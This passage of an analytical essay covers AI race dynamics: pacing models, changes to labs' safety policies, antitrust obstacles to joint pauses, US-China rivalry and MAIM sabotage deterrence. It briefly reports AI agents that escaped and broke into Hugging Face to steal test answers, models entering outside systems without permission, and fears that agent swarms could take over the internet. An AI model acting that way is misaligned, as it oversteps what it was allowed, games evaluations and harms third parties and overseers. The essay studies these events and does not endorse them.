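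Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research. The benefit of the common rule then depends on the assumption that a year of safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. The figures are best read as an example of how much a slowdown could achieve if safety research is that productive.

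In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan accepts that real open-source releases fall short of this, because companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The models differ most on what one firm can achieve by slowing down alone. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals slow down too, and everyone can be better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way, so risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. In the middle region of the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the rival's response depends on which equilibrium the firms are in. None of these results supports the common claim that unilateral restraint is always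 futile, or shows that it can reliably replace an agreement.

Competition can also slow deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or delay to let their rivals experiment first and learn from the results. Delay is more plausible for a new product whose faults appear after release than for a system that could escape control during development.

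Wanting to stay ahead and fearing a rival's progress have different effects in these models. In Armstrong's model, enmity between teams raises the danger because a team can avoid losing only by winning. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a larger β makes restraint easier to sustain because each firm gains more when its rival also slows down. Two laboratories that harm each other a lot can therefore have more to offer in a negotiation than two that barely compete.

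### Safety research that depends on the race

One of the stronger assumptions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is that safety advances at a fixed rate g whatever the firms do, as if universities or governments did all the safety research. But companies do much of it themselves, and racing may use up the staff and computing power that the research needs.

Suppose that, in the worked example, pacing frees resources and raises g from 0.5 to 0.6, while racing leaves it at 0.5. The value of joint pacing rises from 0.4 to 1/2.4, or about 0.417, and the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the firms could agree to pace at a lower level of danger. But if researchers need more capable models to study the next problems, pacing might cut g to 0.4, which would raise the boundary to 0.6.

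Using more computing power for safety may not be a good substitute for time. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. But extra time helps only if people learn something from it. If the danger comes at a steady rate from systems already in use, and not from training new ones, slower development just prolongs the world's exposure to it.

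### Disaster as more than lost profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Real managers would suffer from a catastrophe themselves, so it is hard to apply to them the conclusion that firms will race when the risk is low. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier if firms considered the wider losses.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.4 and the other numbers are as before, so racing is worth 0.4167 and pacing 0.4. If the people in charge also lost an extra amount in a disaster, equal to only a quarter of the value of a firm that paces, racing and pacing would be equally good. With any larger extra loss, both firms would prefer to pace. The apparent deadlock may therefore arise only because the firms' accounts leave out what the people in charge would lose.

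Some decision-makers may care less about future losses than the model implies. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind has few future profits to lose, so it may accept a risk that a secure company would refuse. This may be one reason laggards take more chances, as trailing players did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

The model fits companies better than it fits governments. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the race in their model never ends, and a lead only raises profits. A government that expects the first superintelligent system to settle the contest permanently has more to gain from a short burst of secret development than the model can represent with any rate of profit growth.

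## Competition between AI companies

AI companies compete for several things, and some of these contests are much closer to zero-sum than others. A researcher who joins Anthropic cannot also work for OpenAI, but both companies can use a safety method that Anthropic publishes.

### What one company's gain costs another

Competition for staff and chips is the closest to zero-sum, because nobody can quickly produce more of either. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. Over several years, high pay draws more people into the field and high prices pay for more chip factories, so the competition becomes less zero-sum. Competition for customers is partly zero-sum. A bank that picks one supplier for its coding tools turns the others away, but it may not have been buying AI at all a year earlier.

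Revenue is a rough test of whether competition between AI companies is zero-sum. The table gives annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve), rounded from figures the two companies have announced.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion | 86% |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion | 69% |
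| Spring 2026 | $24 billion | $30 billion | $54 billion | 44% |

OpenAI's share of the total fell by about half while its revenue quadrupled. Both OpenAI and Anthropic gained revenue, but if OpenAI cared only about its share, it lost exactly what Anthropic gained. The shares are approximate, partly because the two companies account differently for sales through cloud providers.

In the first months of 2026 Anthropic added $21 billion and OpenAI added $4 billion, but OpenAI might still have sold more if Anthropic's products had been worse. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a firm loses from its rival's progress but gains when both advance. The pattern may not last, because once most businesses have bought AI, a company will find it harder to grow without taking customers from a rival.

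AI companies share an interest in preventing accidents and keeping the public's trust. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Some customers may have moved to OpenAI's rivals as a result, but the rivals had similar problems. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

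Government restrictions on one company can also extend to its competitors. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and forced the company to delay the model's full release, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

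### Rivals in the companies' own safety rules

Several companies have made written promises about what they will do if a rival is ahead of them or less careful. These promises have changed as competition has grown.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger. A company that means this has little to lose if a careful rival wins, so it has little reason to take risks to prevent that. But OpenAI decides which rivals are careful enough, and a company in fierce competition has a motive to conclude that none are.

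In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, for cases where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had added a similar clause to its own policy in October 2024.

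The reasoning behind such clauses is that safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is plausible for misuse, since a terrorist will choose the system with the weakest safeguards. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because a second system that escapes can do further damage. A clause that covers both kinds of risk allows a company to relax its safeguards in cases where they would still help.

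Nolan reports that OpenAI also left in place a stricter promise to pause development at the "critical" level of risk, the highest in its policy, until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

Anthropic went further in loosening its promises. In 2023 it had promised not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It would still delay development if it believed both that it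 was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

By June, Anthropic was saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It had previously promised to hold back whatever its rivals did. Its new position was that of a player in a stag hunt game, who holds back if the others will. Anthropic still makes one promise that does not depend on what rivals do, at least in words. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company believes AI can be built safely, and that if it ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He did not specify what evidence would change the company's mind.

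### The turn towards pacing

The employees' petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. It did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later rather than a pause. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

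In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The slowdown would give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to check them, without halting training.

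Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been nearly useless in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But if researchers will learn still more from the next generation of models, developers can use the same argument to delay a slowdown again.

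The plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

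The first step matters most for the companies' game, because evaluators inside a company could alert its rivals if it secretly began to race.

On September 29, Donald Trump and senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

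The accord sets no limit on speed and creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A moral promise can be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it works only on companies that care about keeping their word for its own sake. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*).

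Amodei's November essay moved from voluntary promises to law, with five principles for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises them:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block both release and internal training |
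| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervisors |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A waiting period before a much more capable model helps to build the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that a company may not cross without matching gains in safety and security |

Anthropic took some steps immediately. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work during that time. It delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release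 of new advanced models. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

### The race to the top

In Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", one careful company can improve the others. When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure.

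The theory relies on competition for staff, which is nearly zero-sum, to spread practices that every company can adopt. It should work best for practices that job applicants can see and care about. Applicants can tell whether a company publishes its safety tests, but they can hardly judge how well it protects its models from theft. A company's gain is also limited, because a practice stops attracting recruits once every competitor has copied it.

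The main evidence is Amodei's account of recruitment, which is hard to check. The companies' safety policies provide some independent support. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. But companies can also copy weaker rules. OpenAI added its clause on careless rivals six months after Anthropic adopted one. Neither case proves that one company was following the other.

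Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the race to the top. The strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise the others' standards, but a leader also speeds up the whole field by showing its rivals what is possible and giving their investors a reason to demand more speed. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. But we cannot tell from that record how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. If its models brought dangerous capabilities forward by a year, the strategy would do good overall only if better safety practices more than made up for the lost year.

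Amodei also denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The argument for building safe AI first is a separate defence of Anthropic's work and raises its own moral questions.

### Who would benefit from a slowdown

Critics have noted that Anthropic is in the lead while calling for a slowdown. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public in November. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*,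 doubted that Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

A leader can gain if everyone slows down equally. If Anthropic's best model is three months ahead of its closest rival's and every company then works at half speed, the rival needs six months to reach the same point, which gives Anthropic six months to sell the better product. The September plan would therefore have suited Anthropic even if it did nothing for safety. This is a reason to examine the plan carefully, but it does not make the danger less real.

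The November measures are better evidence of sincerity because Anthropic took them alone and gave up some of its own lead to do so. They are still smaller than what Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei favours and attributes the gap to competitive and investor pressure. Investors did not seem alarmed by the shorter wait, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors punish every delay.

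A related objection is that safety rules protect established companies, because a large company can spread the cost of audits over billions of dollars in sales and a start-up can't. Amodei's outline partly addresses this by covering only companies at or near the frontier. A challenger would be exempt while it was small but would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. This is not unfair if a model's risk comes from its abilities, because a new company's model would then need the same checks as an established company's.

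Karpf's most specific criticism is that the evaluators lack enforcement power and independence. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fifth of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there, and that one whom the company's funders pay well is hardly independent. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. The November principles would answer the complaint about enforcement by giving evaluators a basis in law and official testers the power to block a model. They do not by themselves settle who pays the evaluators or where they may work next.

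### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Two companies that agree to raise their prices both gain at their customers' expense. So even if competition between AI companies is not zero-sum, their cooperation may be bad for everyone else. Antitrust law exists partly for this reason, and it makes no general exception for agreements with good motives.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But courts treat some kinds as illegal whatever the justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

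Arguing that the pause is for safety might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. Few company lawyers would rely on that, since a company that loses can owe three times the damages.

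The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a joint agreement, though one firm's failed test still holds back other firms' products. A formal joint agreement carries the most risk. The features that would assure each company that its rivals will pause too, such as firm commitments, shared notices, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

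On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They pointed out that Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, had publicly backed Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They argue that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but they accuse the four companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Public approval of an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, and the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the companies agreed to something.

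Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". The idea did have some support in Congress. Earlier in the year, senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

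Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they can already work together more than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Guidance could make it much easier to share test results or agree on standards. It would be less reassuring to companies that want to limit how fast they each develop AI, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

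Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires every developer to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A statute would also help with assurance, since each company would know that its rivals faced penalties for racing ahead. Amodei's fifth principle, which is close to this, would turn a pact among competitors into a public rule that Congress could debate and change.

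### Slowing down without waiting

Until there is such a law, the legally safest course is for a company to slow down alone, which companies say they cannot risk. Experts told Nolan that a company that did so could lose ground to less cautious rivals. Anthropic made the same case in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The company argued that if one developer paused, another would take the lead and frontier AI would keep advancing.

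The argument that pausing would hand the lead to someone more reckless is much stronger against a long pause than against a short delay. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead can delay for six weeks and still be ahead, but it will almost certainly fall behind if it stops for a year. The argument is also weaker for companies that are not in front. A laboratory in third place may lose money by pausing, and with it some influence over the industry, but it has no lead to hand over.

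Waiting also has a drawback, because no company will slow down if each insists on seeing the others do so first. A company can find out whether its rivals will slow down, while giving up fairly little, by making a short delay that they can observe. If they speed up instead, it can resume at full speed with part of its lead intact. Anthropic's delay is suited to such a test, but its stated purpose is to improve security and alignment. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its own progress on safety by January. He does not make that decision depend on whether OpenAI or Google has slowed down too.

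## Competition between the United States and China

An American law could make every American AI company slow down together, but it would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Opponents of a slowdown often object that China would use the time to take the lead, and that America would lose whatever China gained. Whether these opponents are right depends on what each government wants from AI and whether both want the same thing.

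### What they compete for and what they share

The competition is closest to zero-sum in military matters. Both countries have missile submarines, which deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. The owner of such a system would gain security at its rival's expense. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligent system. Even so, a government that feared losing its deterrent might be quicker to fire in a crisis, which would be worse for both sides.

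Competition for advanced chips is close to zero-sum for countries too, but they have more room to agree on technical standards. Choosing a standard resembles the version of Holmes and Moriarty's game in which both win by meeting, but each prefers a different station. A Chinese or American standard for AI agents would favour companies from the country that set it, but companies from both countries could lose customers if the two standards were incompatible.

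Fear of domination does not by itself make the contest zero-sum, because both governments may prefer a secure balance to a gamble, as with the coin toss for the lead.

The two countries also share some dangers. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in either country could harm both. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for terrorists to cause a catastrophe. They compare this spread to nuclear proliferation, which the United States, the Soviet Union and China all had reason to prevent even though they were enemies. Trade and many domestic uses of AI are positive-sum. For example, a hospital in Wuhan that uses AI to find tumours earlier helps its own patients without making American patients worse off.

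Because the two governments share these interests, their rivalry as a whole is not zero-sum, but that leaves open how much of its lead either would give up to protect them.

### What each government says it wants

The Trump administration's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It recommends loosening regulation, building data centres faster, selling complete American AI systems to allies, enforcing chip export controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It also recommends two measures that would protect China as well: research on understanding and controlling AI, and screening orders for synthetic DNA to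 make it harder to buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus.

Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China proposed a leading role for the United Nations and promised developing countries help with the technology.

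Each country's position suits its own interests. The United States leads in computing power and benefits from keeping its technology exclusive, while China has much less computing power and benefits from sharing and from rules that restrain the leader. China's more cooperative language is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own companies if it were ahead.

### The summits of 2026 and the incident hotline

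Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction and an agreement on AI. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

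CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But in the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American government refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government to an "AI Dialogue". Since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, the agreement to use it does not show that either government expects systems far more capable than humans.

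On September 26, the day after the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to what he called "hoaxes", including climate change. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he said of working with China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described his position in similar terms on October 2, after the voluntary accord with American companies.

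These remarks fit the earlier example of a leader that prefers joint racing to joint restraint because it will probably win and the risk is low. A president who thinks the lead is large and the danger is a hoax would refuse a joint slowdown even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. But Trump's reason for refusing applies much better to sharing technology than to sharing warnings. Warning China that a model has escaped would give away much less than telling it how to train better models, which could end America's lead.

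In a November speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning. To be convincing, the warning would have to include information an attacker would not want to reveal, such as logs of what the agents did or instructions for shutting them down. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due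 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the U.S.-China alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should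 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The promise about military decisions goes further than the one Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The new promise would be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person approved its last target. Each government has a reason to keep the promise as long as it distrusts its own software, but that reason gets weaker if waiting for a person's approval means losing a battle.

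The hotline suggests that neither government sees the rivalry as strictly competitive. It is modest evidence, since governments also sign agreements that demand little of them for the sake of appearances. The tighter chip controls required more sacrifice, and they show that Washington still wanted to hold China back while negotiating with it.

### Are both countries in the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American companies and officials increasingly spoke of racing China to AGI or superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, but that there was little evidence of China running such a race. The danger is that believing in a race could cause one. Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". By contrast, they noted, a commission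 advising the US Congress recommended in 2024 a programme to acquire AGI like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Chinese policy offers some support for this view. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

Sceptics can point to China's 2017 national plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also called AGI the company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that Alibaba was aiming for superintelligence. A company's ambitions do not prove that its government shares them, but this is also true of American companies. A secret state programme would leave few public traces, so the lack of evidence for one is only mildly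 reassuring.

China's emphasis on applications might also reflect a shortage of chips. A government that cannot build the largest training clusters has good reason to promote smaller models in factories, even if it would pursue superintelligence with more computing power. How Beijing used a larger supply of chips would be better evidence of its aims. Putting most of them into one or two enormous training projects would suggest a race for superintelligence, while spreading them among companies that serve customers would strengthen Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

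Despite their different language, the two camps agree that China competes with the United States in AI and that both governments consider the technology decisive for their power. They disagree about what each country is trying to achieve. If China mainly wants widespread use and the United States mainly wants the most capable system, each can get much of what it wants without defeating the other. But this would stop being true if China came to fear what the United States might do with superintelligence. An American project to build superintelligence first could then give China a reason to join a race it had not entered.

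### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a step one state takes to protect itself makes another state less safe, and the other state responds. Both can end up in more danger even though neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose example of defensive weapons appeared earlier, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending.

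Defensive AI is hard to distinguish from offensive AI. The same system can search American software for flaws that engineers can fix and Chinese software for flaws to exploit. A data centre looks much the same from a satellite whether people are using it to design medicines or to plan cyberattacks. It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier than defence, because defenders can use it too.

Chip controls can set off the same cycle. Suppose Washington restricts chip exports only to keep AI out of Chinese weapons. Beijing may see this as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy, and respond by spending heavily on its own chip industry. Washington may then suspect that China is ending its dependence on foreign suppliers to prepare for a conflict, and tighten the restrictions. Each government has evidence for its suspicion, but some of that evidence is the other's response to its own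 actions.

Uncertainty adds to the problem because two governments could both go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so the governments may disagree about which is stronger. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised its weapons.

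In "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make the strategic relationship more stable. As the title suggests, a shorter period of uncertainty might be safer if the main danger is uncertainty about who is ahead. But that would be little comfort if it became clear that one side was about to dominate the other, or that nobody controlled the winning system.

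The security dilemma describes two frightened states, and reassurance would be a mistake if one of them were seeking dominance. To tell the difference, a government can look for actions that a frightened state would take and an aggressive one would avoid. For example, a state that wanted only to protect itself might let inspectors see how it used its largest data centres, if it could do so without revealing how to attack them. A state secretly planning to seek dominance would have much more to lose from an inspection.

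### Which beliefs support which strategies

The table sets out what a government would have to believe for each of six strategies to make sense, and how each could backfire.

| Strategy | Belief that supports it | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Fewer chips will keep the rival behind | The rival builds its own chips and becomes harder to influence |
| Secrecy | The rival will use anything it learns to catch up | The rival cannot tell a pause from hidden racing |
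| State-led project | The first to build superintelligence wins outright | The project alarms the rival into racing or attacking |
| Threatened sabotage | Each side can detect and damage the other's bid for dominance | A false alarm starts a war |
| Verified limits | Both sides prefer joint restraint to joint racing | One side evades inspection |
| Safety cooperation alongside competition | The sides can reduce some dangers without giving up the contest | Easy agreements replace harder ones |

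People who disagree about the nature of the contest can support the same strategy. The United States began broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. Someone who sees a zero-sum contest will favour them because any harm to China's progress helps America. Someone who mainly fears an AI catastrophe may also favour them, because a longer lead gives American companies more time for safety work. The two should disagree about what to do with the lead. The person who fears catastrophe should want to give up some of it to proceed more carefully, and should be willing to relax the controls in exchange for reliable limits on both sides, a trade that would make no sense to someone who sees the contest as zero-sum.

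The argument from caution holds only if the leader slows down. The earlier finding also complicates it, because a large lead that lets the front-runner pause can make the laggard race. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip restrictions as a threat to the fragile détente between the two countries. The restrictions could therefore allow more time for safety work while making an agreement on safety less likely.

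### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former CEO of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now head of AI at Meta) propose to prevent a race through the threat of sabotage. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The three call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

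Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether they expect the project to succeed or fail. If the state keeps control of the superintelligence, its rivals may be at its mercy, and if it loses control, they may all be victims of the same catastrophe. Rivals could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think such projects are so easy to sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

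"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against leaving AI developers alone, because dangerous abilities would spread to terrorists and nobody would guard against loss of control. It also argues that a voluntary moratorium would be unenforceable. It opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites and spies would find the facility, and rivals would try to disable it or build their own.

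States would have to work to maintain MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to make clear which projects would provoke an attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Finally, they suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could confirm what a data centre was doing without revealing its secrets. Rivals could then leave alone the many data centres that serve ordinary customers.

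A small calculation shows what the threat has to achieve. Let V be a state's gain from a successful bid, C its loss if rivals sabotage the project, and s the probability that they find and stop it in time. If doing nothing is worth 0, the threat deters the bid when:

sC > (1 − s)V

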